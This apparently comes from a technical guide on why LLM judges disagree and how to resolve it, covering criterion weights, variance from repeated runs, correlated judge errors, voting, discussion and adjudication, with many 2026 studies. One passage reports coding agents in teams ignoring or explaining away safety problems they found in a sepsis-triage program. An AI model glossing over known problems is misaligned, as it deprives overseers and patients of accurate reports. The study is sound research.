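If the human raters gave every output the same verdict on a criterion, correlations are undefined and kappa is uninformative. The report should print the counts for that criterion and mark the coefficient as not applicable. Leaving the criterion out would hide that nobody has tested the judge on it.

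## What happens when judges apply different criteria

A kappa of 0.4 shows that two judges often disagree, but not why. One may be stricter, may have received different documents, or may give more weight to a particular quality. Some of these differences only shift the scores, while others change which system ranks first.

### Six causes of disagreement

| Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | A judge disagrees with itself about as often as with the other judge | Run each judge several times on the same input |
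| Leniency | One judge scores everything higher by a similar amount, and both put the outputs in the same order | Compare average scores and rank correlations |
| Different weights | The judges agree on each criterion but not on the total or the winner | Compare verdicts one criterion at a time |
| Different readings | Disagreement is concentrated on one criterion and mostly runs one way | Read the explanations to see what test each judge applied |
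| Different evidence | A judge changes its verdict when it gets the other judge's documents | Give both judges the same material |
| A real borderline case | Qualified people with the same rubric and documents also split | Ask several people, and let them mark more than one verdict as reasonable |

Several causes can be present at once. It is best to check the evidence first, because the effects of missing documents can look like those of other causes.

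*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows that a judge can seem strict because it lacks evidence. Three judges of different ability tried to quote the errors in AI-written answers, both with and without the source material. Without it, they marked 73% to 80% of the text of error-free answers as wrong, compared with 25% to 57% when they had it. A stronger model didn't make up for the missing source, as the most capable judge without it scored 0.119 lower than a mid-range judge with it. Missing evidence was only part of the problem, since even judges with the source marked at least a quarter of the correct text as wrong.

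A judge can't report a fault in something it never sees. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on records of AI agents' work, including some with faults that affected the steps but left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw and checked every step distinguished all of these records from the fault-free versions. A judge that saw only the reply received identical text for both versions, and its verdicts differed on one of 200 pairs.

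Giving a judge extra material can also change its verdicts. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of five AI agents that answers questions from Korean policy reports. The last agent checks the finished answer and records its findings. When the researchers withheld those findings from the judge, some grades changed even though the answers were the same.

### Two systems and two sets of weights

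Suppose two AI systems, A and B, write research reports for the shop's manager. A scores 0.9 for evidence and 0.5 for completeness, and B scores 0.6 for evidence and 0.9 for completeness. Two judges agree on all four scores, and there is no random error. They differ only in the weight they give each quality:

| Judge | Score for A | Score for B | Preferred system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence 0.7, completeness 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.69 | A |
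| Evidence 0.3, completeness 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.81 | B |
| Average of the two judges | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |

For example, the first judge's score for A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

A single judge with equal weights would also score A at 0.70 and B at 0.75, so by averaging the two judges, the shop has chosen equal weights without saying so. The weights also depend on who is on the panel. With three judges of the first kind and one of the second, the average weight on evidence is 0.6, and A wins 0.74 to 0.72.

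A ranks first whenever evidence gets more than 4/7 (about 57%) of the weight. The manager can then decide whether weak evidence is a serious enough problem to justify giving it that much weight. If one system were better on both qualities, it would rank first whatever the weights.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that model judges can agree on most qualities of two responses and still prefer different ones. They had 21 models choose the better response in 50,013 pairs and also compare the responses on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the separate comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight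 found the first more insightful.

The 85.9% figure is an average, and agreement was weaker on some important qualities. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate in only 64.2% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Judges therefore disagree partly because they weigh qualities differently and partly because they differ on the facts. The analysis also left out two judges with severe position bias and any comparison whose result changed with the order of the responses.

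Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality by finding the values that best predicted its overall choices. Each judge's weights were stable across different halves of its data (reliability of at least 0.91), but the average correlation between judges' weights was only 0.61. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. People may differ in the same way. In a small set of disputed pairs, seven human raters agreed on 92.8% of the comparisons on individual qualities but on only 57.6% of the overall choices. A split among people therefore does not show that a case is borderline, because they may be weighing the same qualities differently.

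A rubric that names the criteria still leaves their weights open if the judge gives only one overall verdict. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric of six important qualities and compared their overall verdicts with winners calculated from their separate verdicts on each quality. The calculated winners matched the reference labels more often for three judges and about as often for the fourth. The simplest fix is to collect a verdict on each criterion and have software apply documented weights.

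### Why more runs do not solve the problem

The judges in the two-system example would choose the same winners in a thousand runs, because their weights never change. To see what repetition does when there is also random error, we can split a score into three parts:

score = average across all acceptable judges + this judge's deviation + random error in this run

The judge's deviation is the same in every run, while the random error changes. If m judges each run r times, their average score has this variance:

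variance = (judge variance ÷ m) + (run variance ÷ (m × r))

Extra runs reduce only the second term. Extra judges reduce both. With a judge variance of 0.04 and a run variance of 0.02, the results are:

| Design | From judges | From runs | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| One judge, ten runs | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| Five judges, one run each | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

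Running five judges once each takes half as many calls as running one judge ten times, and the variance is less than a third as large. The single judge's variance can't fall below 0.04, however many times it runs.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The team picks its judges at random from all those it would accept, and wants to estimate their average score.
- One judge's deviation does not help predict another's.
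- The random errors are independent of one another and of the judges' deviations, and have the same variance for every judge.
- No error is common to all the judges.

If the last assumption fails, a shared error with a variance of 0.03 would add 0.03 to every row, and adding judges would not reduce it.

The example probably overstates how much it helps to run the same judge again. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of one judge, compared with twice in the example.

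*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of judge affects rankings. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions and then judged the answers. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, depending on the judge. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, tied for first when it was the judge but came last in the panel's ranking.

The researchers then allowed five judge calls per question, each on a different answer from the model under test. The top model differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time when one judge made all five calls, and 20% of the time when the five judges took turns. This test measures closeness to the panel's average, so it can't show whether the panel was right.

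Leniency alone would not have changed these rankings. If a judge adds one point to every system's score, the gaps stay the same. Rankings change when a judge is more generous to some systems than to others. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculates how far this limits the reliability of a single judge, even with unlimited questions:

highest possible reliability = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + variance from judges favouring different systems)

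The number of questions does not appear in the formula. For MT-Bench questions scored from 0 to 5, Anand estimated a limit of 0.60 with nine judges, including weak and outdated ones, and 0.80 with six current judges.

The problem was much smaller when judges chose the better of two answers. The limit rose to 0.986, and stayed above 0.95 when Anand kept only current models. Judges' different priorities may therefore seldom reverse a ranking based on many general questions, even if they often change the winner on a single question. In these paired comparisons, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

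The assumption of independent judges also tends to fail. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives this effective number of independent judges:

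9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6 independent ones. If the deviations of the five judges in the table had the same correlation, the total variance would be about 0.025 instead of 0.012, which is still lower than for ten runs of one judge. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from one Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so the extra votes added almost nothing. They also found that mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

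Even with independent judges, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of what judges prefer on average. If judges give evidence an average weight of 0.5 and the shop wants 0.7, a panel of five hundred will still choose the wrong system.

### A clear winner under only one judge

Rao and Callison-Burch removed different weights as a possible cause in the comparison of three AI research systems mentioned earlier. Both judges gave a separate verdict on each criterion for 65 questions, and the Autorubric software applied the same weights to both sets. The judges ranked the systems in the same order:

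| System | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | +0.118 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | +0.151 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | +0.039 |

The gap between the top two was statistically significant when Claude was the judge (0.073, p = 0.003) but not when Gemini was (0.039, p = 0.219). A team using only one of these judges would have reported either a clear winner or no clear difference, depending on the judge.

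Gemini was a more lenient judge than Claude. In 75% of the 600 verdicts on which they differed, Gemini marked a criterion as met and Claude did not. Gemini's leniency raised OpenAI's score by 0.033 more than it raised the score of Google's own system, which roughly halved the gap between the two systems. Subtracting the same amount from every score Gemini gave would not have restored the gap.

The two results are more compatible than they look from the p-values. The 95% interval for the gap was 0.027 to 0.117 with Claude as the judge and -0.025 to 0.097 with Gemini, so a true gap of 0.05 would fit both. The judges disagreed more clearly about individual questions. They put all three systems in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions (23%), compared with about 17% expected by chance if there were no ties.

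Some of the disagreement probably arose because the judges read the criteria differently. They differed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, such as whether a report assessed a method's limitations, but on only about 15% of verdicts for criteria that required a list. This comparison is rough because Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword and only 27 verdicts involved lists.

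### One criterion, several readings

Safety is a common example of a criterion that seems clear until several judges apply it. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models answer yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o mini's responses. One group of 300 requests sought advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions about people. Another group of 56 involved violence, crime and other obvious harms. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the judges for the English responses:

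| Question for the judge | Advice and decisions | Violence and other obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is the response safe? | -0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is the response helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Judges answering the same question about safety agreed moderately on obvious harms, but no more than expected by chance on advice and decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice responses unsafe because it held that a language model should not give such advice at all, while other judges called most of them safe. Both readings of "safe" are defensible, and the rubric did not specify which to use.

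Some of the low alpha values are partly due to one verdict being rare. In the advice group, the judges agreed on 99.8% of verdicts about refusal, but alpha was only 0.40. Rarity explains much less of the result for safety, where they agreed on only 73.8%. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right. A team that wants consistent verdicts could replace "safe" with narrower criteria, such as whether the response recommends a specific investment or warns that its estimate may be wrong.

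*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, tested more directly whether leniency was the cause. Three judges (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3) scored 200 outputs on each of five measures, and the researchers calculated both alpha and rank correlations.

If one judge scores every output higher than another judge does by the same amount, alpha falls but the rank correlation does not. For example, if one judge scores three outputs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another scores them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the rank correlation is 1 but alpha is 0. In MÖVE, alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.68, and the average rank correlation was within 0.04 of alpha on every measure. If leniency were the main cause of disagreement, the rank correlations would have been much higher than alpha.

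This result rules out uniform leniency as the main cause, but random errors can also change the order of outputs. Dalerci and colleagues checked for these by running GPT-4o mini ten times. The standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 between its runs and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges. Random variation was therefore too small to explain most of the disagreement, unless the other two judges were much less stable.

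A reading of the outputs on which the judges differed most showed that they judged faithfulness to a source differently. GPT-4o mini required the source to state a causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted links that a reader could infer. GPT-4o mini even marked down some answers that matched the reference exactly. It gave the lowest score on 90% of the outputs, so its stricter reading also lowered its average. A team that looked only at average scores might have mistaken this for a difference in leniency and added a constant to GPT-4o mini's scores, which would also have raised its scores for answers that both judges already treated alike.

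Dalerci and colleagues suggest that the stricter reading may suit public administration, where an answer should not go beyond its source. If so, the rubric should require an explicit statement in the source so that every judge applies the same test.

### Which rankings survive a second judge

A single ambiguous criterion can change a ranking even when judges agree on nearly everything else. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) had four AI agents answer 65 clinical questions by searching the medical literature. A judge compared each answer with the conclusions of a recent systematic review published by Cochrane. Gumus ranked one agent above another only if the gap was at least 0.07 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

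When the agents could find the review itself, the first judge's scores did not separate any pair of agents. A second judge agreed with the first on 94% of 8,047 verdicts, but its scores separated three pairs. Most of the difference came from a 4-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source, in a rubric with a maximum score of 10 to 12 points. In a subset of 169 answers, the second judge applied the penalty to 43% and the first to 1%. Without the penalty, neither judge's scores separated any pair.

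Gumus also ran the agents on 40 of the questions with the review hidden. Under the first judge, four leads met the ranking rule:

| Lead when the review was hidden | First judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron over Ornith | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nemotron over Muse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nemotron over Qwen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Muse over Ornith | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Nemotron's lead over Ornith held under all three judges. Without the penalty, all four leads held under the second judge as well. Gumus left the penalty out after seeing the disagreement, so the new figures help locate the cause but do not independently confirm the ranking. The ranking also depended on the agents' message limit, since some agents reached it before answering.

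The rubric did not specify whether the penalty applies to a source that is relevant but indirect, such as a study of a similar treatment. The first judge applied the penalty in 29 cases, and in 18 of them its explanation noted that the answer had described the source as indirect or background. The judges also had to assess relevance from the answer and a list of article identifiers, without reading the articles. A clearer definition of the penalty would help, but the judges may also need the text of the sources.

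Physicians have not yet graded these answers, so the second judge may be right to apply the penalty more often. Until someone settles what the penalty means, a claim is defensible only if it holds under every reasonable reading of the penalty.

### When different criteria are useful

Sometimes an evaluator wants judges to apply different criteria. A shop might have one judge check a report on a new policy against consumer law, another check the costs, and a third check whether customers would understand the policy. If the legal judge passes the report and the cost judge fails it, both may be right.

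When judges apply different criteria, their scores should stay separate. A report that scores 0.9 for law, 0.9 for clarity and 0.3 for costs has the same average as one that scores 0.7 on all three, but the first needs its costs redone, while the second needs smaller improvements throughout. A high score for clarity also shouldn't make up for a legal fault.

Specialists answer different questions, so agreement between them is not a useful measure of their reliability. To test the legal judge, the shop needs a second judge that uses the same legal criteria and documents, and a lawyer's verdicts on some of the reports.

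Khoeurn and colleagues show that a combined score can hide differences between criteria. On a scale from 0 to 2, their five-agent system scored 0.226 higher than a simpler system for completeness. For correctness, it scored 0.060 higher when the judge saw the record of the agents' work and 0.010 lower when the judge saw only the answers, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. It also made at least 3.4 times as many model calls. The simpler system declined to answer about a fifth of the questions that the reports could answer. A policy researcher who needs full coverage and one who needs a single reliable figure could reasonably choose different systems, so Khoeurn and colleagues recommend reporting completeness, correctness, refusals and cost separately.

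If the shop must choose one system, it can still combine separate scores. Someone responsible for the decision should set the weights before seeing the results and publish them with the scores on each criterion. The shop should also report how much the weights could change before a different system won. In the two-system example, a manager who sets the weight on evidence at 0.6 should know that A's lead would disappear at 0.57.

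## Resolving disagreement between judges

A team whose judges disagree has four possible remedies. Each changes something different and has its own blind spot:

| Remedy | What it changes | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the criterion | Every judge's instructions | Show which reading people intended |
| Vote or average | How the verdicts combine | Remove an error that most judges make |
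| Let judges discuss | Verdicts, after judges see each other's reasons | Ensure that the better argument wins |
| Adjudicate | Only the disputed verdicts | Find errors on which the judges agree |

### Rewriting the criterion

When judges keep disagreeing about one criterion, its wording may allow two readings. CalibratedRubric deletes such criteria, but a team can also try to clarify them. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether a language model can clarify criteria without human labels.

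The researchers started with 75 short clauses from existing rubrics. Five judges applied each clause to a development sample, giving a verdict and a brief reason, and the researchers ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most disputed clauses, using the judges' reasons and the outputs they had disagreed on. Some of the rewritten clauses included examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

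Almost any rewrite might raise agreement, for instance by adding examples. As a control, the same model therefore rewrote an equal number of other clauses under the same instructions. The judges (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) then scored new outputs from three datasets that already had human ratings. Alpha in the table is Krippendorff's alpha among the five judges:

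| Dataset | Change in alpha from the original rubric | Difference in alpha from the control | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | +0.074 | -0.007 |
| HealthBench replies | -0.012 | +0.003 | -0.023 |
| Conversational replies | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so its rows aren't comparable with one another.

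On the news summaries, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting other clauses produced almost none of that gain, so disagreement had evidently identified the right clauses to rewrite. But agreement with the expert ratings did not detectably change (95% interval -0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, no change in alpha reached 0.05, the smallest effect Han and Kim had decided in advance to count. The fall in human agreement on HealthBench was not significant after they allowed for the number of tests.

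The HealthBench result is weak evidence against rewriting criteria, because the rewriting model changed only 5 of the 34, and those 5 applied to 15% of the outputs tested. The model also came from the same family as three of the judges, so it may have favoured wording that those judges interpret the same way.

More worryingly, judges using the control rubric agreed slightly better with people on all three datasets than those using the rubric with clarified clauses. Each difference could be due to chance, though the one on the news summaries was almost too large for that. There is no sign that agreeing more with each other brought the judges closer to people.

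### Why disagreement can't choose the reading

Suppose a shop has the criterion "explains how to return the item", and two judges apply it to 100 answers. They agree on 70, and the shop's staff agree with them. The other 30 answers say where to take the item but don't mention that the customer needs a receipt. One judge passes all 30 and the other fails them. The staff would fail them, because a customer without a receipt will make a wasted trip.

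| Version of the criterion | Agreement between the judges | Average agreement with staff |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 85% |
| Adds "including the need for a receipt" | 100% | 100% |
| Adds "the receipt is optional detail" | 100% | 70% |

The split shows that the criterion is unclear, and the judges' reasons may reveal the two readings. But adding either reading to the criterion ends the dispute. An editor who guesses which one the staff want will raise agreement between the judges by 30 points each time, while average agreement with staff over many such criteria will stay at 85%.

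Han and Kim's result on news summaries fits this pattern, though they did not check which readings their editor had chosen. They suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then settling them with a small set of human labels or the original instructions to raters. The shop's two readings give opposite verdicts on all 30 disputed answers, so asking the staff about five or ten of them would settle which reading is right.

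### A wrong verdict without a dispute

Han and Kim found a different fault when they tested their judges on invented answers whose correct verdicts they knew. One HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In the test, a user says that a clinic's directory sends people to Desk Azure to collect a printed visit summary, and asks where to go. The bad reply asks which desk the directory names and which document the user is collecting.

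Claude Haiku 4.5 read the criterion correctly. Its explanation said that the reply failed the first step because it contained follow-up questions. The model then returned "true" for "criteria met", apparently taking "met" to mean that the fault was present. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply, but it returned only a score, so its reason is unknown.

A comparison of these two judges would have shown perfect agreement. The researchers found the error only because they already knew the right verdict. It is safer to ask the judge a positive question, "Does the reply ask the user for more information?", and have software turn "yes" into a fail. The explanation didn't prevent the error, but it let a person see what had gone wrong.

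### What a vote can gain

Voting leaves the criterion alone and relies on the judges' mistakes cancelling out. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge. Real panels are somewhere in between. For example, if the judges give identical verdicts on a random half of the outputs and independent ones on the rest, the majority is right 84.8% of the time.

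A vote can also reduce accuracy. If a criterion is so badly worded that each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent judges is right 35.2% of the time. It therefore makes sense to fix unclear criteria before taking a vote.

Similar arithmetic applies to averages. If each of n judges has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then:

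variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n - 1) × ρ) ÷ n

For five judges and an error variance of 1:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth fewer than two.

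Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones on the main dataset. Their majority vote matched the human label on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A simulation predicted about 94% if the judges had made errors independently. On two other datasets, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than its best member. More elaborate methods, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the simulation's prediction, even with access to the correct labels.

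This comparison is a little unfair to the panel. A team needs human labels to identify the best judge, and Kohli chose the best judge using the same items as the comparison. Without labels, a team might pick the worst of the nine judges, which was right 64.4% of the time on the main dataset. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to guard against a bad choice of judge, but a team that has labels may do as well with one good judge.

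In Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of those (90.9%). Unanimous answers from nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right practically every time.

### Where panels match people

Panels of judges do best on specific criteria. *SLR-Eval*, the benchmark of software designs, ran GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash three times each on every criterion. Each of the nine verdicts was 1 for satisfied, -1 for contradicted or 0 otherwise, and the criterion's score was their median. The median can differ from the most common verdict. For example, if four verdicts are 1, three are 0 and two are -1, the most common verdict is 1 but the median is 0.

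Two human reviewers independently checked 852 of the criterion verdicts and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single AI verdict matched a reviewer's 89.9% of the time on average. The panel's majority verdict matched one reviewer's on 92.4% and the other's on 89.7%. Where both reviewers agreed, the panel matched them 95.8% of the time.

By this test, the panel is about as good as a second human reviewer, but a single judge is too. Combining nine verdicts gained only about one percentage point over using one. The rubric is probably much of the reason both do well, because it left the judges little to interpret. Its yes-no criteria came from experts' reviews of the same designs, and two researchers checked each criterion, changing or removing 24% of the original list.

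Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found a much larger gap on subjective criteria. Five judges and three people rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters:

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
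| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as agreement between two people. On task quality, which covers requirements a rater can verify, it was 88% as high.

Averaging more judges would remove their individual quirks but not this difference. The figures allow a rough estimate of how well the average of an unlimited panel of such judges would correlate with the average of an unlimited group of such people:

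correlation of the averages = judge-person correlation ÷ √(judge-judge correlation × person-person correlation)

The result is 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. It would be 1 if the judges were measuring the same thing as the human raters. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that combining judges moved the scores toward what the judges had in common rather than toward the human ratings.

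They also warn that comparing judges with an average of human ratings can make the judges look better than they are. When they correlated each judge with the average of all three people, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. The judges seemed better than a human rater only because an average is less noisy than one person's ratings. For a fair test, an evaluator can set one person aside and compare both that person and the judge with the average of the other two.

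The contrast with *SLR-Eval* supports the use of specific criteria but doesn't prove that they caused the better result, because the two studies also differ in language and task, and some of the judges in the Indian study, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, are much older. "Hallucinations" is also partly a factual matter, since a rater with the right reference could check many of the claims.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compares a specific criterion with a broad one on the same texts. GPT-5.4 assessed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three different prompts. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then checked whether each of four steps in the legal test was present (the specific criterion) and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5 (the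 broad one).

The judges agreed with one another about comprehensiveness more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average rating (0.16 to 0.33). Each judge matched the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step was present.

Both results are less clear than they look. The students found about 98% of the steps present, so a judge that always answered "present" would have done just as well. Their alpha on comprehensiveness was low partly because they gave mostly 4s and 5s, and their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. The low alpha also limits how closely any judge could match the students. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's rating, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's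 0.33 is respectable by that standard, but Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still low.

The students and the judges also ranked the three prompts in the same order, so the panel may have been good enough to choose a prompt, even though its scores were a poor guide to how comprehensive a particular step was.

### Averages that hide a split

An average can hide a split between judges, just as it can hide a weak criterion. Two scores of 1 and two of 5 average 3, as do four scores of 3. A report should therefore show the spread of scores next to the average.

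Equal weights may also be wrong when one judge quotes the shop's policy and another gives no reason. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution to a related problem, summarising peer reviews that contradict one another. In 65% of papers, reviewers were both positive and negative about how far the work advanced its field. The figure was 60% for clarity but only 8% for compliance.

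One system for summarizing reviews has a language model rate each opinion for specificity, reasoning, justification and plausibility. Where reviewers conflict, the system gives less weight to poorly supported opinions, but even the weakest keeps half its weight before a further adjustment for the quality of the whole review. A minority concern can therefore still reach the summary. On one measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, the system scored slightly higher than the best earlier method, 27.9 compared with 26.9.

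A panel of judges could use similar weights, but those weights would depend on another model's assessment of what counts as good support. A short objection can be decisive even against a detailed argument.

### Letting judges discuss

Discussion can correct a verdict when one judge points to evidence that another missed. It can also spread a mistake when the judge who made it is confident, and once judges have read one another's verdicts, their own are no longer independent. Each judge should therefore record a verdict before the discussion starts.

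RoundtableReview, which Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, follows this rule. Six reviewer agents comment on AI-written research papers. All run on the same model, GLM-5.2, but have different roles and search different sources, such as survey papers, patents or code. The process has five stages:

1. Each agent reviews the paper alone and writes up to three comments.
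2. Each agent marks every other agent's comments as "agreement", "needs improvement" or "disagreement". The system drops any comment that at least three of the five other agents oppose.
3. The agent that wrote a surviving comment keeps, revises or withdraws it.
4. The agents vote on the remaining comments, with more weight for some roles than others.
5. A separate chair agent merges the approved comments into a report.

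Two AI writing systems used the comments to revise 40 papers. Three AI judges preferred the overall quality of the revised version to that of the original in 87.5% to 97.5% of comparisons. The evidence that the roundtable is better than a single GLM-5.2 reviewer is much weaker. With one writing system, two of the three judges more often preferred the papers revised after the roundtable. With the other, two judges more often preferred the papers revised after the single review, and the third was evenly split.

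The roundtable produced 4.2 to 4.3 comments per paper, compared with 12.7 to 17.6 from two simpler reviewers. Discussion explains little of this difference, since the system still produced only 4.4 to 4.5 comments without it. The limits on comments and votes are a more likely cause. Removing the discussion lowered the quality of the revised papers with one writing system, but the effect was less clear with the other.

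Three people also compared revisions of six papers and mostly preferred those based on the roundtable. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.087, so they agreed on individual comparisons only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

Some of the disagreement in the roundtable is artificial. Each agent may agree with at most five comments and must disagree with at least three, and the system changes labels to meet these quotas. If six agents write three comments each, the quotas alone create 18 disagreements, enough to remove up to six comments that every agent thought acceptable. Zhou and colleagues wanted to prevent easy consensus, but the same rule would harm a panel that applies a rubric because it would force judges to dispute correct verdicts.

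Evidence from tasks other than evaluation is also discouraging. In one task from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent and eight coding agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for a single agent's. With Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 36 points.

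The agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the work. They were less likely to test the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they found. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

The most reliable remedy combined a safety specification, which the manager published for the whole team, with one agent that was responsible for meeting it and had authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, the specification alone helped only modestly and inconsistently. The agent with authority alone helped more, but its results were uneven on two of the five models.

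Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and their agents were writing software rather than judging it. Still, the result suggests that a panel needs a written standard and someone with authority to settle what it means, and that having judges criticize each other is a poor substitute for either. The debate experiment in the audit of judge replacements was too unclear to contradict this.

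### Adjudication

Some disagreements have a correct resolution that averaging can only obscure. If one judge passes a response because the judge overlooked its promise of 60 days, and another fails it for that promise, a score of 0.5 is wrong whether or not the policy allows 60 days, so someone has to check the policy.

Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, give unusually complete rules for this. Their benchmark, PhysClosureBench, sets AI agents 50 research problems in physics. Each submission gets a score on 20 criteria worth half a point each, and a separate level from 0 to 4 for how fully it answers the research question. GPT-5.6 Sol does the grading in up to three stages:

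1. **First pass.** The grader applies the rubric without seeing any earlier grade or any other submission.
2. **Targeted review.** A reviewer sees the first grade and checks the decisions that affect the score, the level or whether the attempt is valid. A score of at least 9 out of 10, or the top level, requires a check of one central result and one link in the physical explanation.
3. **Focused adjudication.** This happens only if a remaining disagreement could change the outcome. The adjudicator receives the task, the rubric, the relevant evidence, both earlier assessments and the exact question in dispute.

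The adjudicator first identifies the disputed criterion and its basis in the task, then examines the evidence and decides only what the dispute affects, leaving uncontested decisions unchanged. The final record includes the evidence, the rule and the reasoning behind any change.

Several prohibitions keep the adjudicator from inventing an answer:

- Do not average the grades.
- Do not add requirements to the rubric or supply reasoning that the submission lacks.
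- Do not treat the earlier grades as evidence. They show what is in dispute, not who is right.
- Do not adjust the result to fit an expected distribution of scores.
- If the evidence can't distinguish a valid alternative from a real error, record the uncertainty.

Before a grader can lower a submission from level 4 to level 3 because of a gap in validation, it must name the specific way the conclusion could fail, explain why the submitted evidence doesn't rule that out, and give examples of evidence that would. This requirement guards against vague criticism such as "more validation needed."

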